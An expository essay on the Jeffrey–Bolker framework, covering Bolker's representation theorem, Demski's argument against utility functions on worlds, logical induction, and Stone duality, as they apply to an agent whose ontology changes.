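**Ordering.** The agent can compare any two propositions in the ranking, and its preferences are transitive. If you would rather hear that the picnic is in Alder Park than in Buckeye Park, and in Buckeye Park than in Cedar Park, you would rather hear that it is in Alder than in Cedar. Being able to compare any two propositions is a strong requirement when the algebra covers all sorts of subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a rational person needs a preference between two more people learning to read and two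 more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey and require only that such gaps could be filled without breaking the other rules.

**Continuity** means that preferences do not jump at the limit of a sequence of propositions. As n grows, "the parcel arrives within n days" approaches "the parcel arrives eventually". If you rank eventual arrival strictly between a free afternoon and a trip to the dentist, you must also rank arrival within n days between them for every large enough n. The same applies to sequences of ever narrower propositions, as long as their limit is possible.

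The **averaging** condition applies when A and B cannot both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between either of them and "A or B". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* illustrates this with a choice of museums in Los Angeles. Someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty should rank visiting one or the other below a definite visit to the first and above a definite visit to the second. Bradley (2006) justifies the condition in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* on the grounds that a prospect can turn out no better than its best realisation and no worse than its worst.

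Averaging is weaker than the corresponding axioms in other theories, where the theorist can attach any probability to any prospect. In Jeffrey's theory, as Broome explains, propositions joined by "or" keep the relative probabilities the agent actually gives them, so the agent never has to rank anything like Savage's contradictory acts.

**Impartiality.** Suppose you like Alder Park and Buckeye Park equally, at 10 each, and Cedar Park is worth 0. You think the picnic has a probability of 0.3 of being in Alder, 0.3 in Buckeye and 0.2 in Cedar. "Alder or Cedar" is then worth (0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 6, and so is "Buckeye or Cedar". If the probability of Buckeye were only 0.1, "Buckeye or Cedar" would be worth about 3.3. An observer who knew only your preferences could therefore test whether you consider two equally good parks equally likely by joining each to a third park that is better or worse and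 checking whether you are indifferent between the two combinations.

The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition is used. Suppose A, B and C are mutually incompatible, and the agent is indifferent between A and B and between "A or C" and "B or C", but not between A and C. It must then be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with both A and B. For example, if a fourth park, Dell, has a value of 5 and a probability of 0.2, then "Alder or Dell" and "Buckeye or Dell" are both worth (3 + 1)/0.5 = 8.

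Jeffrey wrote of impartiality, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "The axiom is there because we need it". He added that its justification is our prior belief in the result we want to derive from it. Broome agrees that this is unsatisfactory, since the explanation of the test already assumes that the value of a disjunction is a probability-weighted average. But he thinks Savage's axiom that the prize should not affect which event a person prefers to bet on makes sense for the same kind of reason, and presupposes expected utility just as much.

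### Bolker's theorem

Jeffrey acknowledged in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that Bolker's theorem came before his own book and made it possible. Bolker published the proof a year after the book, as pure mathematics, in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). He then interpreted the theorem for decision theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

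The theorem places two conditions on the algebra. It must be atomless, and it must be complete, which means that one can join any collection of its propositions with "or", even an infinite one, and the result is still in the algebra. (This is a different sense of "complete" from the one that applies to preferences.) The agent's preferences cover every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one. If they satisfy the four axioms, there is a probability measure P and a signed measure V such that the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when

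V(A)/P(A) ≥ V(B)/P(B).

The desirability of A is this quotient, V(A)/P(A).

A measure here is a function that adds up over incompatible propositions, so V(A or B) = V(A) + V(B) when A and B cannot both be true. P is never negative and gives the certain proposition a value of 1. V can be negative, which is what "signed" means. Desirability is like the density of a material, with V as mass and P as volume. When you put two lumps together, their masses add up and so do their volumes, but the density of the whole is an average of the two densities, weighted by volume.

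The desirability equation follows in one line. For incompatible A and B,

Des(A or B) = (V(A) + V(B))/(P(A) + P(B)) = (Des(A) × P(A) + Des(B) × P(B))/(P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose the agent's credence that the heater will run is 0.5. Running it on a cold night then has a probability of 0.35 and a value V of 3.5, and running it on a mild night has a probability of 0.15 and a V of 0.6. The probabilities sum to 0.5 and the values to 4.1, so the desirability of running the heater is 4.1/0.5, or 8.2. V has no obvious psychological meaning, and Broome suggests thinking of it as a convenient construction, the product of desirability and probability.

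Bolker (1998) explains what impartiality contributes to this result in slides from a later talk, *The Logic of Decision*, which shares its title with Jeffrey's book. Any preferences that satisfy averaging, whether or not they satisfy impartiality, can be represented by a function J(x, A) that adds up over incompatible propositions and increases with x. The desirability of A is the value of x at which J is zero. Impartiality holds exactly when J has the form x × P(A) − V(A), which is zero when x = V(A)/P(A). Without impartiality, the agent still ranks every disjunction between its parts, but one probability measure and one value measure may not be enough to generate the ranking. Bolker compares impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and also calls it a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles. The theorem guarantees that suitable measures exist, though usually more than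 one pair fits the same preferences.

### No complete worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a coin toss to justify the assumption that the algebra is atomless. However specific a proposition is, one can divide it into the case where some further toss would land heads and the case where it would land tails.

It follows that no proposition in the algebra is true in exactly one possible world, because such a proposition could not be made more specific. We can still think of propositions as sets of worlds, but the agent has no proposition that picks out a single world, and so no preference about one. Similarly, if every region on a map has some area, each region contains smaller ones and none is a point. Savage's states and outcomes therefore have no counterpart in this algebra, and Broome concludes that the value of every proposition in it depends on probabilities as well as on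 wants.

One can also derive an ordering of this kind from a utility function on states. Bolker's standard example of preferences that average ranks each set of states by the expected value of such a function over the set. His theorem instead starts from preferences among propositions, and its conditions do not mention a function on states.

An atomless algebra can still lack the propositions an agent would need when facing a new ontology. An endless series of coin tosses is enough to make an algebra atomless, because the result of another toss can always divide a proposition further. The agent with the heater could have an atomless algebra built from temperature, humidity and coin tosses, satisfy every axiom, and still have no proposition about electrons.

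### Why the impossible proposition has no desirability

The impossible proposition is the one false in every possible world, such as "the heater runs and the heater does not run". Its probability and its V are both 0, so the quotient would be 0/0, which is undefined. In the desirability equation, there is nothing to average because there are no ways for the proposition to be true.

Averaging rules out assigning the impossible proposition a number. Suppose the agent ranked it below some proposition A. The two cannot both be true, so by averaging, "A or the impossible proposition" would have to rank strictly below A. But that disjunction is true in exactly the worlds where A is true, so it is A, and A cannot rank below itself. Ranking the impossible proposition above A leads to the same contradiction. The agent would therefore have to be indifferent between A and the impossible proposition.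 Since this holds for every A, it would have to be indifferent between all propositions.

Propositions that the agent gives a credence of 0 cause the same trouble. If P(B) is 0, then "A or B" has the desirability of A, which violates averaging if the agent prefers A to B or B to A. According to Broome, Bolker's answer is to leave such propositions out of the algebra. A reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objected that an event with a probability of 0 can still be possible, such as a physical constant taking one exact value out of a continuum. Bolker's algebra avoids this case because it contains propositions about ranges of values, each with a positive probability, but none about a single exact value.

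The certain proposition, by contrast, has a desirability, which is the average over everything that might be true. If leaving the heater off is worth 3, this average is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.6. Many writers choose the scale so that the certain proposition has desirability 0. Good news then has a positive desirability, bad news has a negative one, and something you already knew has a desirability of 0.

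### The framework and the rules for choosing

Jeffrey originally added the rule that you should perform the act with the highest desirability. Philosophers now call this evidential decision theory, and many reject it because of cases like this one, which Broome takes from David Lewis. You and your twin must each act nice or nasty, and you care only about your own gain. If you both act nice, you get 5 each, and if you both act nasty, you get 1 each. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You think so much alike that you are 90 per cent sure your twin will do whatever you do.

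The desirability of acting nice is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and that of acting nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, so by Jeffrey's rule you should act nice. But your choice has no influence on your twin's. If q is your credence that your twin will act nice, and q stays the same whatever you do, acting nasty is better by 1 + q. Causal decision theorists conclude that you should act nasty, because following Jeffrey's rule here means mistaking a sign of a good result for a cause of one.

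Broome accepts the objection to the rule but not to the theory of value behind it. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would have reason to be pleased, since your twin would probably do the same. The desirabilities describe this correctly, even if they are a poor guide to what to do. Joyce, who is himself a causal decision theorist, goes further and argues that causal decision theory needs Jeffrey's account of desire. On his analysis, both camps evaluate an act on the supposition that the agent performs it and then average in Jeffrey's way. Evidential theorists use credences conditional on the act, while causal theorists use the agent's credences about what would happen if it performed the act. In his words, "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective". (His equations sum over atoms, so they would need restating for Bolker's algebra.)

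The dispute about twins therefore does not settle whether value belongs to propositions. An agent can describe what it wants in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework and still choose by a causal rule. Changing the rule would not change the agent's algebra of propositions or what any of them means.

### One algebra at one time

Bolker's theorem concerns a single preference ordering on a single algebra and doesn't involve time. Decision theorists describe learning with a separate rule, conditionalisation, which sets the agent's new credences to its old ones conditional on what it has learned. If the agent with the heater learns that the night is damp, it can value running the heater at 4, which was already the desirability of running it on a damp night. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the rule covers only propositions the agent had already given a positive probability. "The night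 is damp" must therefore be in the algebra before the agent learns it.

Suppose instead that the agent adopts quantum mechanics and, with it, a different algebra. If its new preferences satisfy the axioms, Bolker's theorem gives a probability measure and a value measure for the new algebra, as it did for the old one. The theorem does not connect the new measures to the old ones, even where both algebras contain the same proposition, because each axiom applies only to propositions within one ranking.

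## The argument that utility functions are not basic

Jeffrey and Bolker showed how an agent can value propositions without first valuing complete states. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues that this is the better way to think about rational agents. He calls the position conservative because it keeps almost all of expected utility theory and rejects only a common view of what a utility function is.

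### Reductive utility

Demski calls that picture reductive utility, and it combines three claims. The first is that a world is a possible physical configuration of the universe, made of some basic stuff such as quarks or vibrating strings. Elementary statements about this stuff, such as where each particle is, are logically independent of one another and together determine everything about the world. The second is that a rational agent's preferences come from a function that assigns a number to each world, so a complete description of a world leaves no uncertainty about its value. The third is that this function is computable, meaning that a program can take the description of any world and a margin of error, and will always output a number within that margin of the world's utility.

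Demski did not recall seeing anyone defend this view in writing and acknowledged that he might be attacking a straw man. He later explained that another alignment researcher had said similar things to him around 2019, and that his own version of the view was somewhat more extreme than necessary.

The first two claims help explain why new physics can be so disruptive. If the universe consists of quarks and an agent values beauty, its utility function must compute from the quarks where the beauty is. In Demski's terms, the function must contain a beauty detector. De Blanc's heating agent has a temperature detector in the same sense, and when the agent adopts quantum mechanics, the detector no longer receives the kind of input it was built for.

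### Starting from what the agent can think about

Demski's alternative starts from the agent instead of the universe. An agent has beliefs and values about whatever it can think about. Tables have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from its experience. Ben Pace, who had held something like the reductive view, illustrates the change in a review of the essay. He thinks that if he had woken up in a world of wands and spells, he could have acted in it, so his starting point cannot have included the physics he later learned.

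Demski makes this precise with the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which doesn't require complete worlds. He compares it to pointless topology, which studies regions of space without assuming that they consist of points. Reductive utility defines the value of a proposition as an average over the worlds in which it is true, whereas Demski's agent values propositions directly. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

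Demski's agent can connect the things it values to the underlying physics through beliefs, which it can learn gradually and hold with some uncertainty. A detector is part of the utility function, so it has to be complete from the start. Suppose the agent values "the room is warm" at 10 and "the room is not warm" at 0. It then learns of some quantum condition Q, and comes to believe that the room would be warm with a probability of 0.95 if Q held. If it cares about Q only for the sake of warmth, it assigns Q a desirability of 9.5 without having to define warmth in terms of quantum states.

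That seems an advantage over de Blanc's agent, but it doesn't depend on abandoning utility functions. One could define four states by whether the room is warm and whether Q holds, and give both warm states a utility of 10. The advantage comes from dropping the claim that worlds are physical configurations. The example also assumes that "the room is warm" can still be expressed in the new ontology, and that the agent is indifferent to Q apart from its effect on warmth. Neither assumption follows from the agent's original value of 10.

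### Why no program can evaluate every history

Demski mostly criticizes the third claim, that the utility function is computable. In his example, you get a utility of 10 if you ever press a button and −10 if you never do. A complete history is an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you press the button and a 0 for every other day. The obvious program for computing the utility reads the string until it finds a 1 and then prints 10. If the string contains only zeros, the program runs forever.

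No program, however clever, can evaluate every history to within one unit. For the history with only zeros, such a program would have to print a number no higher than −9. It finishes after a limited time, so there is a latest day that it reads, say day 1,000. If the button is first pressed on day 1,001, the program reads the same digits and prints the same number, but the correct utility is 10.

In general, a computable utility function must be continuous, meaning that two histories that first differ late enough must have nearly equal utility. For example, if pressing the button on day t were worth 1/2ᵗ and never pressing it were worth 0, a program could compute a history's utility to within 0.001 by reading its first ten days.

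Demski argues that an agent could have this preference and act on it without evaluating any complete history. This is his reply to a defender of reductive utility who might be glad to exclude such a troublesome preference. In his example, the agent starts with a credence of 1/2 that it will never press the button, and a credence of 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ that it will press it on day t. After n days without a press, its credence that it will ever press the button has fallen to 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

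| Days without a press | Credence that the agent will ever press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Every figure in the table is quick to calculate. Pressing the button immediately is worth 10, so this agent would press it on the first day.

Demski notes in passing that one could also keep an underlying set of worlds and require only that expectations be computable. The agent in the table could have an uncomputable utility function on histories, and its expectations would be the same. The example therefore shows that an agent doesn't need to compute the utilities of worlds, but not that it has no such utilities.

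Demski's button example also has little to do with ontological crises. The agent thinks in terms of days and presses throughout, and its only difficulty is that some histories are infinitely long. The procrastination paradox, from which Demski takes the button, concerns self-reference. An agent leaves the button to its successor, which trusts its own successor to press it, and so on. According to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, this can go on forever only if the chain of successors has no guaranteed end. In a finite universe, one of them eventually presses the button.

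### A computable process with an uncomputable value

Demski's example depends heavily on the convenient credences he chose, as Kosoy's review shows. Suppose a mechanism picks a computer program by tossing a coin for each binary digit, then runs it at one step per day. If the program halts, the mechanism presses the button that day. As before, the value is 10 if the button is ever pressed and −10 if it never is.

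This process is easy to simulate. One can also calculate the probability of a press within the first hundred days by running every program that could finish in a hundred steps and adding up the probabilities of those that do. But the probability that a press ever comes is the probability that a random program ever halts, known as Chaitin's constant, Ω. No program can compute Ω to arbitrary precision. The initial expected utility is 10 × Ω − 10 × (1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so no program can compute that to arbitrary precision either.

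Running the programs for longer gives better lower bounds on the expected utility. If those that halt within a million steps had a combined probability of 0.3, the expected utility would be at least −4, but we could not tell from these runs how far above −4 it was. Waiting does not make the problem easier. The probability hₙ of a press within n days is computable. After n days without a press, the probability that one will still come is (Ω − hₙ)/(1 − hₙ), and anyone who could compute this could also compute Ω.

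In Demski's version, the agent has a credence of 1/2 in "I never press the button". Bolker's continuity condition prevents an agent facing Kosoy's mechanism from also picking a convenient number. As n grows, "a press comes within n days" approaches "a press comes some day", so the credences in the first must approach the credence in the second. An agent with the correct credences about every finite period is therefore committed to Ω.

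Kosoy asks how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the expectations an agent needs are computable. Her example shows that valuing propositions doesn't guarantee computability, but it doesn't answer her question. She also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather researchers understood the computable case first. Demski and Kosoy could settle this dispute without discussing changes of ontology.

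### Expectations as prices

Demski regards the Jeffrey–Bolker framework as a step towards his preferred version of his view, which uses logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to logical and mathematical statements before one can prove or refute them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why standard probability theory cannot do this. If B follows from A, a coherent agent must be at least as confident of B as of A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every provable fact of arithmetic does, so a coherent agent would have to be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating any digits. An agent that wonders what its own program will do is in a similar position.

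Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner buys and sells shares at a price equal to its credence, while a slow deductive process proves one theorem after another. A trader is a strategy for placing orders each day based on the prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process proves the sentence, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

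A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that computes its orders in polynomial time can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They describe the no-exploitation condition as a weaker form of the traditional requirement that nobody be able to offer a rational agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the deductive process proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if it never determines which. This matters for a theory of value because no observation ever reveals the true utility of a prospect, but traders can still exploit inconsistencies among the prices.

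To extend the theory from truth to quantities, Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable, which is a formula that the underlying theory proves to have exactly one value, though the reasoner may not know which. The reasoner's expectation for a variable X between 0 and 1 comes entirely from its attitudes to sentences. It is the average price of the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/k", "X > 2/k" and so on up to "X > (k − 1)/k". If k is 4 and the prices are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the expectation is 2.2/4 = 0.55.

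In Demski's proposal, utility is a variable of this kind, and the agent no longer needs a function on worlds. The agent may revise its expectations of utility in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit. Demski only sketches this. He says that there are several ways to set it up and that he hopes to work out the details later.

The approach also offers a partial reply to Kosoy's mechanism. Each day, a computable logical inductor can, by definition, compute a price for "a press comes some day". It doesn't need Ω, because the price is only a provisional estimate. Kosoy knew that Demski hoped to use logical induction this way and remained unconvinced.

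### An agent that waits forever

Demski acknowledges that his proposal has limits. In the simple button problem, an agent with any doubt about its future behaviour will press immediately. But if waiting has some real benefit, an agent based on logical induction could wait forever.

Suppose pressing a button is worth 10 before a certain program halts and 20 afterwards, and never pressing it is worth −10. The program will never halt, but the agent's theory cannot prove this. A theorem in *Logical Induction* then ensures that the agent's credence that the program will halt does not fall to 0 in the limit. If that credence settles at 0.8, waiting for the program to halt has an expected utility of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14, which is more than the 10 from pressing now. The agent therefore waits, and has the same reason to wait on every later day.

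Demski compares the agent's belief to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number and whose existence contradicts none of the usual axioms of arithmetic. Similarly, an agent can consistently believe that it will press the button some day, even though there is no actual day on which it will. Demski adds that the agent's builders might strongly object to its behaviour, and that he does not yet know how they could give it feedback to prevent the mistake. The agent's values are clear throughout, but its belief about the future is wrong.

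### Logical induction and new theories

Some results in *Logical Induction* bear on changes of ontology, though Demski's essay does not discuss them. The most encouraging one concerns theories that the reasoner knows nothing about. Suppose the formal language contains a symbol with no assigned meaning, such as "∈". In the limit, a logical inductor gives positive probability to the hypothesis that this symbol obeys all of the infinitely many axioms of standard set theory. The same holds for every theory that is consistent with what the reasoner can prove and whose axioms a program can list. An agent with enough spare symbols would therefore never entirely rule out a new physics that it could state with them, whereas the diamond machine could consider only universes made of classical atoms.

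This helps the agent believe the new theory, but not decide what the theory implies for its values. Suppose it comes to accept that atoms have nuclei, but its definition of diamond does not settle whether carbon-14 counts. Traders can exploit an agent whose answers are inconsistent, but two agents could value carbon-14 quite differently and both be consistent.

The criterion also constrains an agent only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after arbitrary changes to its prices on finitely many days. Their example is to set every price to 0 on the 23rd day. An agent could therefore have absurd values for a hundred years after adopting a new physics, then recover, and still satisfy the criterion. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to ensure that an agent gets through a particular crisis safely. Garrabrant and colleagues do not offer their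 algorithm for this purpose, and they say that it is impractical and does not make decisions.

### What the framework leaves open

Kosoy agrees with Demski that an agent should not have to change the domain of its utility function whenever physics improves, but she thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers "only some hint of a solution at best". In her view, a complete solution would have to explain what language the agent constructs its propositions in and how observations change their desirability, and include proofs that the resulting theory gives useful guidance. She adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she favours, deals with the problem while keeping a utility function.

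Conditionalisation partly answers her point about observations, but it does not help an agent that learns something it had no proposition for. Logical induction does not help either, because it starts with a formal language, and the agent can have an expectation of its utility only if that utility is a formula in the language. The language can contain spare symbols, but someone still has to specify how the old terms relate to them.

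Demski later wrote that he had combined three separate points and "set up a false dichotomy for illustration". The first is that we can define beliefs directly on events, without worlds, and that doing so is more flexible and closer to how people reason. The second is that the same holds for utility. The third is that an uncomputable utility function looks strange as a function on worlds but more natural if the agent has only a coherent set of expectations. He added that Richard Jeffrey seems to have had most of these insights decades earlier.

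The points can be assessed separately. Someone who insists that every utility function must be computable can still agree that agents value events, and someone who accepts uncomputable utilities can still define them on worlds. Only the first two points bear on a change of ontology. They explain how an agent can value warmth without defining it in terms of particles, but not what the agent should value when it no longer has a clear idea of warmth.

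### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein posted online in February 2025, defends the same framework on different grounds and hardly mentions computability. They want a decision theory to represent the world as the agent sees it, including the agent itself, and propose two conditions. Richness requires the model to contain every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, such as "I will pick up the pen". Austerity requires it to contain only what the agent considers genuinely possible.

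Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein argue that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework meets both conditions. They argue that Savage's theory meets neither, because Savage's agent has no credences about its own acts and has to rank impossible acts.

One reader objected in the comments that Savage's theory can be rich too if its terms are stretched, so that an act is anything the agent ranks and a state is anything that, together with the act, determines a consequence. The reader also suspected that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory demands more, since the agent has to supply a more elaborate set of objects to rank. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, partly support the first point. They fix an act in Savage's model, so that each state leads to a definite consequence and becomes what they call a comprehensive state. They define a desirability relation on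 sets of these states. If the relation satisfies their axioms, some similar to Savage's and others to Bolker's, it ranks events by their conditional expected utility. An agent can thus value events in a model built from states, but because the act is fixed, this does not by itself give the agent credences about what it will do.

Another reader asked what it means for an agent to be able to "meaningfully consider" a proposition, and gave an example. Every day for a week, you choose between two envelopes, one of which contains $100. You forget each choice afterwards and cannot choose at random. The experimenter places the money randomly on the first day, and on each later day puts it in the envelope you did not choose the day before. Suppose your credence in "the money is in envelope 1 today" is 1/2 and you always take envelope 1. You would expect to win $350 over the week but would win only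 $50 on average, because the money is always in envelope 2 after the first day. If you lower your credence to 1/7 and always take envelope 2 instead, the money will be in envelope 1 after the first day.

The reader concluded that the sentence about today does not express a proper proposition and should have no credence. A defender of the framework replied that one first has to give "today" a precise meaning, and that richness only requires the model to include the credences an agent actually has. The puzzle shows that the theorist has to decide what counts as a proposition before applying the framework, although it concerns knowing what day it is rather than new physics or lost concepts.

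Another worry about austerity concerned counterfactuals. If the model leaves out whatever the agent is certain will not happen, it seems unable to account for regret over a choice. Defenders of austerity replied that much counterfactual reasoning is really about the future. For example, if you repeatedly choose between two rooms, one of which contains $100, you may say that you should have entered the other room as a way of drawing a lesson for the next pair. They conceded that not every counterfactual can be explained this way, and that some versions of causal decision theory might violate a strict form of austerity.

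Both conditions apply to an agent's view of the world at a particular time. When a physicist first thinks of quarks, richness requires a larger algebra but does not determine how valuable the new propositions are. When someone becomes certain that there are no ghosts, austerity removes "the ghosts are happy" from the algebra but leaves open what they should value instead.

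## Whether a state space can be rebuilt from the propositions

An agent in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory has no preferences about complete worlds, but a theorist may still be able to construct such worlds from the theory's propositions. Marshall Stone proved in the 1930s that every Boolean algebra has the same structure as some collection of sets of points, with "and", "or" and "not" corresponding to intersection, union and complement. These points behave much like states. If a utility function can also be defined on them, the two formalisms differ less than the argument for using propositions implies.

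### Building the points

Stone (1938), in *The Representation of Boolean Algebras*, explains that for an algebra of propositions the construction amounts to assigning truth values. Each point makes every proposition true or false in a way that respects logic. The certain proposition must be true, "A and B" must be true exactly when both A and B are, and exactly one of A and not-A must be true. A point can also be treated as the set of propositions true at it. This set is consistent, and it is maximal because any other proposition would contradict one already in it.

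The smallest algebra about the warmth of a room has four propositions. They can be marked true or false in sixteen ways, but only two of those ways are logically consistent.

| Proposition | Point w | Point c | Set of points where it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is warm or not warm (certain) | true | true | {w, c} |
| The room is warm | true | false | {w} |
| The room is not warm | false | true | {c} |
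| The room is warm and not warm (impossible) | false | false | empty set |

The sets in the last column form the algebra of sets whose existence follows from Stone's theorem. The union of {w} and {c} is {w, c}, just as "warm or not warm" is the certain proposition. In the same way, the sixteen propositions built from "the night is cold" and "the heater runs" give four points, one for each cell of the original heater table.

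Stone regards the finite case as almost trivial. Infinite algebras are harder because one has to show that, for any two different propositions, there is a point where one is true and the other is false. Otherwise, two different propositions could correspond to the same set of points, and the sets would not match the algebra.

*Stone Duality for Boolean Algebras* (Tressl, 2023) proves that if B does not imply A, there is a point at which B is true and A is false. The proof takes a set of propositions that contains B but not A, contains every logical consequence of its members, and is as large as possible, so that adding any other proposition would bring in A. Whenever this set contains "C or D", it must contain C or contain D. If it contained neither, adding C would bring in A, and so would adding D, so "C or D" and the rest of the set would already imply A, and the set would have to contain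 A. Since the set contains "C or not-C" for every proposition C, it contains either C or not-C. The set is therefore the required point.

Choosing a set that is as large as possible relies on Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory. The lemma guarantees that such a set exists but gives no method for finding it.

### Points that no proposition describes

In the four-proposition algebra, each point has a proposition that is true only there, but an atomless algebra has no such propositions. One example is the algebra of all propositions that depend on finitely many tosses in an endless series of coin tosses. Each point of this algebra is an infinite sequence of heads and tails, and no proposition is true at only one sequence because each leaves the remaining tosses open.

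The propositions do not determine a unique state space either. Stone notes that his construction gives the largest one without superfluous points, and asks how many points one could remove without changing the algebra. In the coin example, one could keep only the sequences that are all tails from some toss onward. Every proposition about finitely many tosses that can be true is true at one of these sequences, so they are enough to distinguish all the propositions.

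Bolker's algebra must also be complete, which makes the points stranger. Suppose that at one point, "the first n tosses are all heads" is true for every n. The proposition that all the tosses are heads has probability 0, so Bolker's algebra identifies it with the impossible proposition, which is false at every point. Infinitely many propositions are therefore true at this point while their conjunction is false. Every point of a complete atomless algebra has a defect of this kind. Any finite number of propositions true at a point are consistent with one another, but the points are not possible worlds in the ordinary sense. For any particular infinite sequence of propositions, however, the points where every proposition is true but the conjunction is false have a total probability of 0, so calculations of probability and value can ignore them.

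### Recovering the utilities

Bolker's theorem gives a probability measure P and a value measure V on the propositions. His continuity condition makes both countably additive, so the value of an infinite disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of their values. Broome points out that averaging rules out infinite values of V, just as it rules out possible propositions with probability 0.

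These are the conditions for the Radon–Nikodym theorem, and Fremlin, in *Contents of Measure Theory*, lists a version of it for Boolean algebras with a measure. The theorem says that if V is finite and countably additive, and is 0 wherever P is 0, then V has a density with respect to P. The density is a function u on the points such that

V(A) = ∫_A u dP, and so Des(A) = V(A)/P(A) = (1/P(A)) ∫_A u dP.

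The desirability of A is then the average of u over the points where A is true. So preferences that satisfy Bolker's conditions can always take the form of his standard example, even if the agent has never considered a state.

To see where u comes from, suppose an agent thinks tonight's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 degrees. It values "the temperature is between a and b" at (a² + ab + b²)/30.

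| Proposition about the temperature | Desirability |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 10 degrees | 3.33 |
| Between 5 and 10 degrees | 5.83 |
| Between 6 and 8 degrees | 4.93 |
| Between 6.9 and 7.1 degrees | 4.90 |

As the range narrows around 7 degrees, the desirability approaches 4.9, which is the natural value for u at 7. For a temperature of x degrees, the same procedure gives x²/10.

We could change u at exactly 7 degrees to a million without affecting any of the agent's preferences, because a single temperature has probability 0 and adds nothing to an average. The preferences therefore determine u only up to changes on sets of points with probability 0. The agent has a utility function in the sense that some function on points yields its preferences, but it has no view about the value of any one point. It doesn't need to compute the function either, as the button example in *An Orthodox Case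 Against Utility Functions* showed.

A second kind of looseness follows from a uniqueness theorem of Bolker's that Broome sets out. Suppose an agent cares only about whether the room is warm. We can describe it as having a credence of 0.5 in warmth, with a desirability of 1 for "warm" and −1 for "not warm". We can equally add half of V (credence times desirability) to P (credence) and leave V as it is. The credences are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the desirabilities are about 0.67 and −2. A desirability of d becomes d/(1 + d/2), which increases with d, so the agent ranks all propositions as before.

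In general, we can replace V with aV + bP and P with cV + dP, for any constants with ad − bc > 0 that keep the new P a positive probability measure. Savage's theory does not allow P to change this way, because it also requires preferences over arbitrary gambles, which provide more evidence about the agent's credences. In Bolker's theory, P is unique only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound. Otherwise, even after we rebuild the points from the algebra, several combinations of credences and utilities on those points fit the agent's preferences equally well.

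### Changes of algebra as maps between states

Stone's construction also applies to changes of algebra. The lecture notes *Categorical dualities in logic* describe the relation between algebras and their spaces of points as a two-way translation that preserves all information. If a rule gives each old proposition a counterpart in the new algebra and respects "and", "or" and "not", it determines a map in the opposite direction, from the new states to the old ones. The old state assigned to a new state is the set of old propositions whose counterparts are true in the new state. This set is a point of the old algebra because it settles every old proposition consistently.

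If the agent adds "the room is damp" to the four-proposition algebra, it gets four states. "Warm and damp" and "warm and dry" both map to the old state "warm", and the other two map to "not warm". At least one new state maps to each old state, because every old possibility is still possible. De Blanc's φ also runs from new states to old ones, and it is a map of this kind when it sends each new state to a single old one.

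Making a proposition impossible instead removes states. Hans, who believed in the ghost in his attic, had three states: a quiet ghost, a noisy ghost and no ghost. If he comes to regard ghosts as impossible, "there is a quiet ghost" becomes the impossible proposition, and "there is a quiet ghost or no ghost" becomes the certain one. Only the state with no ghost remains. Stone describes this as obtaining the new algebra by suppressing points. The remaining state can keep its utility, but "there is a quiet ghost" no longer has a desirability.

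| Change in the algebra | Relation between the states |
|---|---|
| The agent divides old propositions into finer ones | Each new state maps to one old state, and every old state has at least one new state |
| Some old propositions become impossible | The new states are a subset of the old ones |
| New possibilities appear that no old proposition covers | The old states are a subset of the new ones |

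The first two changes can occur together. If Hans stops treating the ghost as a possibility and starts to distinguish mice in the attic from draughts, both of his new states map to "no ghost", and neither maps to a state with a ghost. Any change that gives every old proposition a counterpart is a combination of these two. The third change is the second in reverse, but it differs because the agent had no state, however coarse, for the new possibility.

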